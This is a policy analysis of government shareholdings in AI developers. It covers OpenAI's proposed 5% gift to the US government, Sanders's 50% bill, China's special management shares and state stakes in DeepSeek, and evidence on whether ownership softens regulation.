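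Sanders's office also says that if AI companies fell in value, the companies would bear the losses instead of the government. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, so it would have no purchase money to lose, but the fund would still bear half of any fall in the companies' value. Futurism similarly argues that OpenAI's fund would tie people's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts, when the government could expand unemployment insurance instead.

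Patterson, who has worked with sovereign wealth funds for nearly 30 years, doubts that an AI fund could help people quickly. Alaska's fund took six years to make its first payment, even though it receives oil money every year. An AI fund that received a single gift of shares would grow only if the companies did. Deciding who should benefit would also be hard, since the fund could pay everyone or only people who lose their jobs to AI.

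A cash tax could share the gains more simply. Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance, responded to OpenAI's offer with "JUST. TAX. THEM." The federal corporate tax already takes 21% of a company's taxable profit, about five times what a 5% shareholder could claim from the profit left after tax. But shares have an advantage over a profits tax because they can rise in value while a company is still losing money, as OpenAI is. If investors are right about AI's future, a government that accepts shares now will gain more than one that waits to tax the profits.

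### Would a donated 5% steer OpenAI?

A 5% stake would not let the government choose any of OpenAI's directors, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints them all. It would also give the government less financial leverage than an ordinary investment, because the stake would be a gift and the government would have no further payment to withhold.

Axios suggests that the shares could go into Trump accounts, which are investment accounts for children, instead of being held by the government. Families would then receive the gains, but officials could not use the shares in a dispute with OpenAI unless the government kept the voting rights.

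The government would have the most leverage before it accepted OpenAI's gift of shares. If OpenAI badly wanted the government as a shareholder, officials could ask it to sign a side agreement, such as one letting independent experts test every major model before release. None of the reported terms includes such a promise. Even if OpenAI made one, it would be hard to credit the shares, because the White House was already deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models and could have asked for outside testing as part of that process.

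Kalash proposes separating the goal of raising money from that of changing what AI companies do. A public fund would hold non-voting shares or warrants for the income, and the state would bargain separately for public benefits in return for the help it gives the companies, such as energy infrastructure, research grants or defence contracts. Those benefits could include safety testing, cheap computing power for universities and access for researchers.

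A donated stake might influence the government more than it influences OpenAI. Axios points out that the government would have a financial interest in its own decisions about whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model.

### Would half of the votes steer a developer?

Sanders wants the fund to change what AI companies do. He wrote in the New York Times that his bill would let the government block harmful decisions and push for helpful ones (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). The fund's seven commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency.

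With 1,000 of Larkspur's 2,000 votes, the fund could block any proposal that needed more than half, but the other shareholders could do the same if they all voted together. Some shareholders rarely vote, though, and directors of Delaware companies ordinarily need only more votes than the other candidates. If the owners of 50 private shares didn't vote, the fund could win every seat on Larkspur's board by 1,000 votes to 950. NOTUS says the plan would effectively put the companies under federal control, and that is probably right for most listed companies.

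The bill's effect is harder to predict at companies with special classes of shares. The bill requires new shares in every class, so Anthropic would apparently have to give the fund copies of both the special share that carries its founders' 50.1% of the votes and the share that the Long-Term Benefit Trust uses to elect most of the directors. The founders could then no longer outvote everyone else, but the fund and the trust might disagree about which directors to elect, and the bill has no procedure for breaking such a tie.

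The bill would also let directors chosen by the fund put public safety ahead of profit, even if the company's other owners lost money, and would bar shareholders from suing over it. Such a director could vote to delay a model for a month of extra testing despite the lost sales. Of the three proposals, only this one would give the government a direct way to impose costly safety measures.

Another clause could weaken that power by barring the commission from using its votes in competing companies in a way that coordinates how they compete. Suppose the commission wanted OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI business all to delay their next models for a month of testing. If all three delayed, none would fall behind the others, but a court might well decide that the commission had coordinated their competition. The commission would then have to press each company separately, and each could object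 that a delay would let its rivals get ahead.

Opponents think the bill would damage the companies it covers. Reason's *Bernie Sanders proposes AI tax to give everyone 1000 a month* (2026) calls the bill a seizure of property and objects to its new regulatory regime. Analysts told The Center Square that the bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive work abroad. It would still tax many companies that reincorporated overseas as American, but it could not stop investors from backing foreign developers. That seems a serious risk for companies that raise tens of billions of dollars at a time, because a US developer would lose half the value of any new money it raised.

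### Why a company would offer its own shares

OpenAI says it wants the public to share in the gains from AI, and Altman has argued that a financial stake is the best way to do that. Many outsiders also see a political motive. The *FT* (2026) wrote that OpenAI "seeks to clear political obstacles by securing financial buy-in" from the administration. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favour. Hillman, who runs the Council on Foreign Relations' count of federal stakes, has called it closer to political insurance than industrial policy, according to Patterson. He thinks government investment makes most sense where private money is scarce, which is hardly the case for the leading AI companies.

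Kalash explains that giving the government a small stake could be worthwhile as insurance, because it may cost a company's owners less than heavy regulation, a competition case or a forced break-up. At OpenAI's July valuation, a 5% stake was worth $42.6 billion, while the 50% stake the Sanders bill would take was worth $426 billion. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, also wants the government to take as much as half of the companies, and he dismissed the smaller offer as "tip money".

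The timing does not show which motive mattered more. Altman first raised the idea more than a year before Sanders announced his bill, so he was not simply reacting to it. But OpenAI already had reasons to want Trump's goodwill in early 2025, and it could have wanted both to share its gains and to protect itself. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman and Sanders have since discussed how their plans overlap.

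The protection would also depend on who else took part. If every leading developer gave up 5%, the government would have less reason to favour OpenAI, because OpenAI would not be the only one whose success made the government richer. David Sherman of the cloud computing network io.net told Axios that a deal with OpenAI alone would give one company "a government stamp of approval" and hurt competition.

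### Where the companies and David Sacks stand

Anthropic has supported the general idea of sharing ownership, but a person familiar with the matter told Reuters in July that the company and the White House had not discussed a government stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). In a policy paper, Anthropic backed "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", which are investment accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens. The Sanders bill also quotes an Anthropic proposal for a sovereign wealth fund that would "shape the sector's behavior" as well as distribute wealth. That proposal goes further towards steering than anything in the published passages of OpenAI's paper, but it does not commit Anthropic to giving the fund shares.

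Sanders's bill lists Elon Musk as another supporter of a fund, but it quotes him calling only for a "universal HIGH INCOME" paid by federal cheque, which a government could provide without owning any part of xAI.

NOTUS and Axios quote neither Microsoft nor Meta on the proposed stakes, but NOTUS reports that technology companies strongly oppose the Sanders bill. Microsoft and Meta would have particular reason to oppose it, because the bill would require both to separate their AI work from the businesses that pay for much of that work.

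David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until earlier in 2026, opposes government ownership. He blamed AI executives for frightening people with predictions of mass job losses and wrote, "I could almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax." But he warned that ownership would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that he said had already begun. He fears that a government with direct control of AI could use it to rewrite history, watch citizens and reward approved behaviour.

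Sacks's warning applies much more strongly to a stake with half the votes than to a non-voting 5% stake. But a small stake could still grow, and a later president could try to attach new conditions to it. Axios says Sacks is worried partly about what Democrats might do with such stakes. Any shares Trump accepted for the government would pass to his successor unless he had already sold them or given them to the public.

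## Do state investors in other countries steer the AI developers they own shares in?

China's government has great influence over its AI developers, mostly through law, licensing and the Communist Party rather than shareholdings. Its 1% holdings in units of ByteDance and other internet companies do, however, give it a board seat and power over what the platforms publish. Democratic governments that back a domestic developer have mainly asked it to build in their country, and have often provided computing power instead of buying shares. Funds from the Gulf and Singapore own parts of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but none of the three companies has announced a director chosen by these funds.

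### One per cent of ByteDance

In April 2021 a state-owned company bought 1% of Beijing ByteDance Technology, which holds licences for the news app Toutiao and for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Yang and Goh (2021) traced the buyer to three state entities, including a fund backed by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator. The buyer paid 2 million yuan, or about $300,000. That price would value the whole unit at about $30 million, at a time when investors valued ByteDance at well over $100 billion, so the state was evidently buying something other than a claim on profits.

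Chinese officials call such holdings "special management shares". Unlike many golden shares, they also give the state a seat on the company's board. The Financial Times obtained the unit's charter and described it in a 2023 article that the NZ Herald republished. The state shareholder nominates one of three directors. It chose Wu Shugang, a party official who had run the CAC division that supervises online commentary. Wu votes on business strategy, investment plans, mergers and the pay of the top three executives, though the other two directors can outvote him on some of these matters.

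They cannot outvote Wu on content. The unit needs his approval to appoint or dismiss its editor-in-chief, who acts as its chief censor. He may also chair its content safety committee or name its chair, and he can call a board meeting at any time. These powers come from the charter, so a 0.1% holding could have carried them too.

China's media regulator advised state bodies in 2016 to ask companies for a stake of at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content. In 2017 the Cyberspace Administration of China ordered all online news services to adopt the system, according to Sayari's *China's Use of Golden Shares*. The social media company Weibo says in its annual report for 2025 that a state-linked company paid 10.7 million yuan in 2020 for 1% of its main licence-holding business. That investor appoints one of three directors and can veto certain decisions about content and some future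 fundraising.

Chinese companies have tried to negotiate which state body becomes their shareholder. The short-video company Kuaishou sold a 1% stake to Beijing's state broadcaster, and the streaming service Bilibili wanted a shareholder from Shanghai, its home city. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, pushed for one from Shenzhen. It seems to have failed, because The Standard's *China takes stake in Tencent unit* reports that a company owned by the investment fund of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) paid 600,000 yuan for 1% of a Tencent subsidiary.

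ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all develop advanced AI models, but the published powers of their state shareholders concern media. Wu could raise an AI project when ByteDance's Chinese unit discusses strategy, but the reported charter gives him no power to decide how ByteDance trains a model or when it releases one. ByteDance says the unit has no say in the company's operations outside China.

The content powers also don't clearly count as steering, because steering has to serve the public. A state director may well serve the public by having a dangerous medical hoax removed. Removing criticism of the government changes the company's conduct just as effectively, but few people outside the party would call that a public benefit.

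### State money in the model developers

The Chinese state owns larger stakes in some younger AI companies, but those stakes come with fewer known powers. *Built and Owned* (2026), a report by WireScreen, a company that analyses corporate records, traced the shareholders of five independent Chinese developers as of August 2026 back to their ultimate owners. If a city owned a fifth of a fund and the fund owned a tenth of Larkspur, the invented company from earlier sections, this method would count the city as owning 2% of Larkspur.

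| Developer | Government ownership traced | Who controls the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.28%, held by a national AI fund | Its founder, with 81.6% |
| Moonshot AI | 18.1%, spread over 18 government bodies | Its founder holds 51.8% |
| Zhipu | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University | Eight shareholders acting together, with 30.2% |
| StepFun | Shanghai state investors joined in January 2026; no percentage available | Its founder is chief executive |
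| MiniMax | None given | Its founder, through shares with extra votes |

The 18 government bodies that together own 18.1% of Moonshot probably have less power than that figure suggests. None appears on the company's own register, because they hold their stakes through funds and partnerships, and a fund's manager normally decides how to vote its shares. The national pension fund has the largest stake, at 7.4%, and a district office has one of the smallest, at 0.1%. A pension fund probably wants a good return, while a district may want jobs. The party could in principle tell them all to press for the same thing, but even then Yang Zhilin, the founder, would hold more than half of the Beijing company.

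WireScreen's figures cover only the companies' Chinese businesses, except for MiniMax, where they cover the whole listed group. Moonshot's foreign investors may hold their shares through a company registered abroad, so 18.1% of the Beijing business may be a smaller share of the whole group. WireScreen also warns that nominees and special voting rights can separate ownership from control.

### DeepSeek

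The Hangzhou AI company DeepSeek began as part of its founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund and long took no outside money. Its first funding round, in June 2026, raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), including 20 billion yuan from Liang himself. Tencent put in 10 billion yuan and the National AI Industry Investment Fund, a state fund, 1 billion, according to 陈 (2026), in *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊*.

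Tencent and the other outside investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages. They got financial information and priority in later funding rounds but no voting rights, and they cannot sell for five years unless DeepSeek lists its shares sooner. Only the state fund bought shares directly, with voting rights and without the restriction on selling.

The state fund does not seem to have paid extra for these terms. Company records cited in Eastmoney's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) show that the investors' partnership owned about 8.52% of DeepSeek, and that Tencent owned just over a third of the partnership. Tencent therefore paid 10 billion yuan for about 2.8% of DeepSeek, while the state paid 1 billion for 0.28%. Both prices value the company at roughly 350 billion yuan. DeepSeek still gave the state better rights, perhaps because refusing would have been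 unwise.

Those rights still give the fund very little power. Liang can outvote the fund on anything, since it holds only 0.28% of the shares, and none of the reported terms gives it a director or a say over content like the state has at ByteDance. As a direct shareholder, the fund can attend meetings and inspect some company records. Its investment may also help DeepSeek with customers and officials, who can see that a national fund has backed the company.

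State investors put much more money into DeepSeek's second funding round, in October. The Information obtained details of the round for *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, and Eastmoney's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) gives the main figures. State investors supplied about 27% of the 105.5 billion yuan raised, compared with 2% of the first round. The national AI fund put in another 1 billion yuan. The telecoms companies China Mobile and China Telecom, the insurer China Life and two state-backed securities firms each put in between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan.

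That 27% is a share of the money raised, not of DeepSeek. At the June price, the state investors' 28.5 billion yuan would have bought about 6% of the company, and less at a higher price. The state investors may also have no votes. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that registration records list China Mobile and China Telecom as members of a new partnership set up for the round. Members of the first partnership had no votes, and no published document shows whether members of the new one do.

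The state semiconductor fund usually called the Big Fund invested in DeepSeek only indirectly, although reports in 2026 described it as an investor. It helped finance the national AI fund, which holds the DeepSeek shares directly, when the government set that fund up in 2025. The Big Fund also owns shares in the chipmakers SMIC and CXMT, both of which joined DeepSeek's second round. The 27% figure appears to count these two as industrial companies, so a broader definition of state money would give a higher number.

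China Mobile and China Telecom run large networks of data centres, and SMIC makes AI chips for Chinese designers. All three could ask DeepSeek to use their equipment, much as Amazon got Anthropic to work on its chips. DeepSeek would have its own reasons to agree. According to Eastmoney, DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target during the round partly because Nvidia's best chips were getting more expensive.

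### Where China's public venture money went

DeepSeek is unusual because most Chinese AI companies that take state money are small and obscure. For *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) compiled records of 1,863 government venture funds with $912 billion in total capital. The funds often invest in other funds, which invest in still others, so the researchers traced the money through up to four layers to reach companies that made something. This accounted for more than 90% of the total. They identified AI companies by searching business registrations for terms such as "machine learning" and "robotics".

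Between 2000 and 2023, government funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI companies. Private venture funds clustered in the rich coastal provinces, and some poorer provinces had almost none. Government funds were spread much more evenly, roughly matching where the AI companies were. Local governments' funds supplied a larger share of the public money in poorer regions. If the state aimed to bring investment to those regions, it did so by choosing where to invest and did not have to change what any company did.

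Government funds also backed companies with weaker records. At the time of investment, the average company chosen by private funds had produced three times as much software as the average company chosen by government funds. The government-backed companies' software output then grew faster, by around 500% by the end of 2023. But they had started from a lower base, and the privately backed companies had still produced more software in total by then.

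In this study, which the Congressional Research Service cites, government money came first for 71% of the 4,115 companies that received both government and private venture investment. More than half of the 9,623 government-backed companies had no recorded private venture investment. Either government backing did not attract private investors to those companies, or the companies did not need them.

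Beraja and colleagues found better evidence of a signal in a second comparison. Private investors were much more likely to follow when a government fund had picked a company directly than when the money had reached it through another fund. The effect was stronger for companies that had produced little software, which gave investors less information to judge them by. If private investors cared only about the cash, the route should not have mattered so much. They may have trusted the officials' judgement of the company or valued its connection to the officials, and the study cannot fully separate these explanations.

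Some investors and fund managers would rather avoid government ties. Beraja and colleagues cite a field experiment that Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu ran in China's private investment industry. Fund managers rated invented profiles of possible investors, knowing that their answers would affect which real investors they met. On average they disliked investors with government ties, and the best-performing managers disliked them most. This suggests that the companies with the most choice of investors are the hardest for a state investor to reach.

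The venture capital study measures how much software the companies registered, but not its quality or whether the government had asked for it, so it provides little evidence on steering. It also cannot show that the public money was well spent, as SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a Stanford summary of the research, notes. The data end in 2023, the year DeepSeek and Moonshot were founded. WireScreen's later tracing adds the companies that now matter most. WireScreen found that state money usually reached them through funds, after they had started.

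### Shares, law and the party

DeepSeek had no known state shareholder until June 2026, so it is a useful test of what the Chinese state can do without shares. When R1 became famous in January 2025, DeepSeek's chatbot declined to discuss the 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have made companies that offer generative AI to the public legally responsible for what it produces. The main duties, according to Weibo's annual report, are to pass a security assessment and register the algorithm if the service could influence public opinion, and to stop any illegal content the model produces, retrain the model and report the matter to the authorities.

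These duties are the same whoever owns the company, and officials have added to them. Since September 2025 companies have had to label AI-generated content, and in March 2026 ten authorities issued rules requiring companies whose research touches on sensitive subjects to have ethics committees. The CAC has also reportedly intervened in purchasing, telling the largest technology companies in September 2025 to stop buying an AI chip that Nvidia had designed for China. That order probably hurt the companies to some extent, and it did not depend on a shareholder's vote.

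ByteDance's history also suggests that the Chinese state can steer a company through regulation, probably faster than it could as a shareholder. In April 2018, three years before the state bought its 1% stake, regulators ordered the company to close a popular joke app. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised in public the next day. He promised to expand the company's content-checking staff from 6,000 to 10,000 people and to strengthen the work of the Communist Party inside the company, which already had a party committee.

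The special management share makes control of content quicker and more detailed, though the company would have obeyed the regulator anyway. Chinese law already required services that stream live news to have a chief editor, but a state director can help choose that person and can object before an item appears, whereas a regulator usually acts afterwards.

A small state shareholding brings a company little in return. China gives new licences for online video services only to companies that the state owns or controls. A state shareholder has held 1% of Weibo's licence-holding business since 2020, but that stake does not make the business state-controlled, and Weibo says it still cannot qualify for a video licence.

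The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that China has little need to seize its AI developers because it can already direct them through party channels, security reviews, government purchasing and access to computing power. A takeover might also drive away the researchers who make the companies valuable. The essay does not compare the tools. But the cases of DeepSeek before 2026 and ByteDance before 2021 support its main claim, since both companies did what the state wanted while the state owned none of their shares.

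### Governments that want a developer at home

Democratic governments usually invest in an AI developer to keep a capable one in their own country, not to change its conduct. They don't want to depend entirely on American or Chinese companies. By the counterfactual test, the investment works if the developer would otherwise have failed, moved abroad or grown more slowly.

France's state investment bank, Bpifrance, has backed the Paris AI developer Mistral since its first funding round, which raised €105 million in 2023. Bpifrance has not published what it paid or announced any special rights. It also took part in a €1.7 billion round in September 2025. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML supplied €1.3 billion of that round and received about 11% of Mistral and a seat on its strategic committee. Mistral had plenty of private backers in every round, so it would very probably exist without Bpifrance.

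The French state has had more visible results as a customer than as a shareholder. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced an agreement that lets the military use Mistral's models on computers under French control. France could have signed it without owning shares in the company, although having a supportive shareholder inside the government may have helped Mistral win the work.

The British government set aside up to £500 million in 2025 for a Sovereign AI Unit, which can invest in promising AI companies and help them get computing power so that they start and grow in Britain. Its whole budget would have bought about 0.04% of Anthropic at the November 2026 offering price, so it can have real influence only over much smaller companies. Access to a public supercomputer may be worth more than the cash to a start-up that needs one for a month.

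Canada has used both investment and subsidy to support Cohere, a Toronto developer that sells mainly to businesses. PSP Investments, which manages pensions for federal employees, led Cohere's $500 million funding round in 2024, and the state-owned Business Development Bank of Canada invested the following year. The clearest condition came with the subsidy rather than the investments. In December 2024 the government promised Cohere up to C$240 million towards computing capacity in a new Canadian data centre. Cohere would have needed the capacity anyway, so the subsidy mainly influenced where the company bought it.

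South Korea has asked for more, and has used access to chips to get it. In August 2025 the government chose five teams to build Korean foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. It gave the teams access to scarce AI chips and data, and said it would drop some of them after regular evaluations. The teams agreed to release their models openly. In January 2026 the government dropped two teams, including one led by the internet company Naver. Naver's model used an image-reading component from Qwen, a model made by China's Alibaba, and the government ruled that Naver's model was not independent enough.

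Korea's contest gave the teams a strong reason to build the component themselves, when a company that only wanted a good product might sensibly have borrowed it. This is probably the clearest steering by any of these democratic governments. The state kept its leverage because it could threaten every few months to withdraw the chips. It is unclear whether the result was worth the extra cost, because a Korean component may work no better than a Chinese one that anyone can download and inspect.

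Japan's economy ministry runs a programme called GENIAC, which pays part of developers' computing costs without taking a stake in them. In return, it expects them to share what they learn with one another. Sakana AI, the Tokyo company in which In-Q-Tel later invested, was in the first group. The sharing condition could change a developer's behaviour at little cost, since the developer might otherwise have kept useful lessons from a failed training run to itself.

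### Gulf and Singaporean money in American developers

The Gulf states and Singapore have invested in the leading American AI companies. In most cases only the size of the whole funding round is public, not what each fund paid.

MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund for AI, joined OpenAI's $6.6 billion round in October 2024. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and Singapore's GIC joined Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025. In February 2026 GIC co-led a $30 billion round that valued Anthropic at $380 billion, and MGX was among the other main investors. MGX and the sovereign wealth funds of Qatar and Oman also invested in xAI in 2024. Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, said in February 2026 that it had invested $3 billion in xAI, and that holding became SpaceX shares when SpaceX took over xAI.

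These sums bought small stakes. A fund that invested $1 billion in Anthropic in February 2026 would have received about 0.26% of the company. Given who controls the boards of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, none of the funds could elect a director with its votes alone.

Abu Dhabi's first large holding in Anthropic carried no votes. In 2024, the administrators of the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its stake of about 8% in the company. A company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, bought nearly $500 million of the shares. Anthropic had reportedly refused to let Saudi Arabia bid, on national security grounds.

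By the following year Anthropic wanted Gulf money itself. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the change in a message to staff that leaked in July 2025. He wrote that he was unhappy about enriching authoritarian governments, but that Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without the region's capital. He wanted purely financial investment. He also saw a risk that investors could gain influence by means other than votes, because a company hoping for more money in the next round may find it harder to refuse their other requests.

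The Gulf states' other main request has been for data centres. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a large one in Abu Dhabi with G42, an Emirati AI company. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser, chairs both G42 and MGX. In November 2025 Humain and xAI announced plans to build a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia and to offer xAI's chatbot, Grok, across the country. Humain made its $3 billion investment three months later.

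The shareholdings may not explain the data centres. OpenAI and xAI were looking everywhere for electricity, and the Gulf has plenty of energy, land and money to build with. The two governments could have offered all of these without owning shares. Their investments may have made the offers more attractive, or may simply have been part of the same friendly relationship.

The shareholders also could not complete the Abu Dhabi data centres by themselves, because the chips needed export licences from the US government, which had no stake in OpenAI. The Commerce Department did not approve the first large sales to the Emirates until the autumn of 2025, after pressing the country to invest more in the United States.

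## Does owning shares make a government a weaker regulator?

A small stake gives a government only a slightly stronger financial reason to go easy on an AI company, because it already collects about a fifth of the company's profits in corporate tax. The political reason can be much stronger, especially if a president has presented the investment as a personal success and can dismiss the officials who enforce the rules. Research on publicly owned utilities and on banks that took public money shows that public backing can go with weaker enforcement and more risk-taking, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a minority shareholding. Non-voting shares, the most popular safeguard, do not remove the financial conflict of interest.

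### The argument, step by step

Rules can lower a company's value, and a government that owns shares loses money when the value falls. If officials take that loss into account, they will write softer rules or enforce existing ones less firmly.

*The Shareholder President* (Strada, 2025) illustrates this with ChemCo, an invented maker of cleaning products whose largest shareholder is the US government. A whistleblower tells the Securities and Exchange Commission that ChemCo has hidden evidence that its best-selling cleaner causes cancer. A ChemCo executive complains to the White House. The president, who faces an election soon and has boasted about the investment, orders the commission's chairman to close the case or be fired.

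A government shareholder would have a financial reason to support some rules, including a few bad ones, because rules do not always lower a company's value. A delay for extra testing hurts a developer less if its rivals all have to wait too. A rule that is expensive to follow can help large developers by keeping smaller ones out. A rule that prevents a disaster protects the shareholders of the company that would have caused it.

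When a rule does lower the share price, the loss may be small for a state. At OpenAI's July 2026 valuation, a rule that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost a US government with a 5% stake about $4.3 billion, or roughly 0.06% of its annual spending. When a product does harm, a government also bears some costs that private shareholders can mostly ignore, through hospitals, emergency services and lost taxes.

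It is less certain that officials would care about a loss on the shares. The staff who write a testing rule do not receive the profits, and their agency's budget does not depend on them. The president in Strada's example is worried about embarrassment, not the Treasury's money. That worry could be stronger when the government owns 1% of a famous company than when it owns 30% of one that voters have never heard of.

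Even a worried president can soften the rules only if the regulator takes orders from him. For 91 years, US presidents could not dismiss members of many independent commissions without a good reason. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court voted six to three to end that protection, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains that presidents can now remove the heads of most independent agencies at will. Strada expected this ruling and argued that it would make government shareholdings much more dangerous than they were in 2008, when independent agencies helped run and police the rescues.

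Some of the most relevant officials were not independent to begin with. For example, the Commerce Department, which took the government's stake in Intel, also writes the export rules for advanced chips and houses the federal centre that tests AI models. But a federal shareholding would give California or the European Union no reason to be lenient, so a developer would still face other regulators, though the federal government could override state law.

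### What a stake adds to corporate tax

The federal government taxes corporate profit at 21%, so a company with $100 of taxable profit pays $21 and has $79 left for its shareholders. A 5% stake would give the government a claim to another $3.95, raising its total share to 24.95%. A 50% stake would give it a claim to another $39.50, for a total of 60.5%.

Suppose an agency has to decide how thoroughly a developer must test its models. Let *s* measure how strict the rule is. The rule brings the public a benefit of 10*s* − *s*²/2 billion dollars, so each increase in *s* helps less than the one before, and increases beyond 10 reduce the benefit. The rule costs the company 4*s* billion dollars in profit.

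Suppose also that the agency looks only at the public benefit and the Treasury's loss. If the state's share of profit is *t*, one more unit of strictness costs the Treasury 4*t* and brings the public an extra benefit of 10 − *s*. The agency raises strictness until the two are equal, at *s* = 10 − 4*t*.

| What the agency counts | Share of the company's loss | Strictness it chooses | Public benefit minus the company's whole loss |
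|---|---|---|---|
| The Treasury's loss, with no stake | 21% | 9.16 | $13.0 billion |
| The Treasury's loss, with a 5% stake | 24.95% | 9.00 | $13.5 billion |
| The Treasury's loss, with a 50% stake | 60.5% | 7.58 | $16.8 billion |
| The company's whole loss | 100% | 6.00 | $18.0 billion |

The 5% stake barely changes the rule, while the 50% stake softens it considerably. The softer rules are better in this example, because an agency that counts only the Treasury's loss ignores most of what the rule costs the company's other owners, and so starts out too strict. A larger stake makes the agency count more of that cost.

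The result reverses if the agency would choose the right level without the shares. Presidents since Ronald Reagan have told federal agencies to weigh the costs of major rules to everyone, including companies. An agency that did this would choose 6. If it then counted the loss on the government's shares a second time, a 5% stake would move it to 5.84 and reduce the net benefit by only about $12 million. A 50% stake would move it to 4.42 and reduce the net benefit by about $1.2 billion.

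The model simplifies a good deal. Many developers make losses and pay little or no corporate tax, so a stake would change their government's financial interest more than the model suggests. With no tax, the agency that counts only the Treasury's loss would choose a rule of 10 without a stake, 9.8 with a 5% stake and 8 with a 50% stake. The model also treats a dollar lost on shares the same as a dollar lost in tax, though a fall in the value of a famous stake makes news and a fall in tax receipts usually doesn't. If officials cared five times as much about losses on the shares as about lost tax, a 5% stake would move the rule from 9.16 to 8.37.

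The model also assumes that the agency knows how much good the rule does. Nobody can put a reliable figure on the benefit of preventing a rare catastrophe, and that uncertainty lets officials choose a low estimate if they want a softer rule. The model covers only the writing of one rule for one company, so it cannot show whether an official would quietly drop an investigation or treat a rival more harshly.

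### How regulators treat publicly owned utilities

The best large study of enforcement concerns facilities that governments own outright. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared public and private operators subject to the same US environmental laws. It used records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and on 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned about 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities.

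The comparison adjusts for differences such as the size of a facility, its past violations and the income of the surrounding area.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking air pollution rules in a given year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious air pollution violations | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Violations of drinking water health standards | 14% more | Yes |
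| Missed water tests and reports | 29% more | Yes |
| Any warning or penalty after an air violation | 1% less likely | No |
| A fine after an air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

Public facilities broke the rules more often, and regulators were less willing to fine them for air pollution. The evidence of leniency is weaker than the evidence of rule-breaking, since only one of the three differences in enforcement is statistically significant. The difference in air pollution violations was no longer statistically significant when Konisky and Teodoro looked at all large polluters instead of just power plants and hospitals.

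Their explanation is mostly political. A public utility's managers need elected officials to approve higher prices before they can pay for better equipment, while a private company can usually pass on the cost more easily. Fining a town's water department takes money from the people the rule is meant to protect, and the regulator can hardly shut the department down. Public bodies also have powerful political allies. After the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court decisions over its Tellico Dam, Congress exempted the dam from the law.

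Little of this would apply to OpenAI with a 5% public stake. The company could raise its own money, and private owners would bear 95% of any fine. Local governments owned most of the public facilities in the study, while state and federal officials enforced the rules, so the regulators generally had no investment of their own to protect. The study supports the view that regulators find it awkward to punish other parts of government, but it does not test whether they go easy on a company because their government would lose money.

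It also doesn't show that public ownership is a mistake. Konisky said in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) that privatisation could bring its own problems, including a loss of accountability, and that stronger incentives and more help for public agencies might also work.

### Banks that took public money

US banks offer a closer comparison, because the government took minority holdings in private companies that it also regulated. In 2008 and 2009 its Capital Purchase Program put $204.9 billion into 707 financial institutions, in return for preferred shares and, at listed banks, warrants.

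*Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2012) studied 521 listed institutions, of which 416 applied for the money, 329 won approval and 278 accepted it. It compared approved banks with financially similar ones that officials had turned down, and used data on individual mortgage applications to separate the banks' choices from changes in who wanted to borrow.

After approval, banks took more risk. Compared with rejected banks, they raised their acceptance rate for mortgage applications with above-average loan-to-income ratios by 4.9 percentage points. The average interest yield on their large corporate loans rose by 23.1%, a sign of riskier borrowers. Their ratio of capital to assets rose by 13.6%, which made them look safer by the measure regulators watched most closely. But their estimated risk of default rose by 21.4%, because they chose riskier loans and investments within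 the categories that the rules treated alike.

The shareholding itself probably did not cause the increase in risk. Fifty-one banks were approved but did not take the money, so the government never became their shareholder, yet they increased their risk by a similar amount. Repaying the money also had little effect on risk. Duchin and Sosyura think the most likely explanation is that banks and investors took approval as a sign of which banks the government would rescue next time. Officials may also have approved banks that were going to become riskier anyway, though the result held when the researchers matched similar banks and used local political connections to account for how officials chose. *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2014), the article published later, reports the same overall pattern.

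Public money does not always encourage risk. When German regulators forced capital on their weakest banks, the banks generally took less risk afterwards. The capital signalled that the authorities thought a bank was in trouble and were watching it closely, whereas in the United States approval for public money marked a bank as worth saving. A government that bought into an AI developer as a national champion would also be signalling that the company was worth saving.

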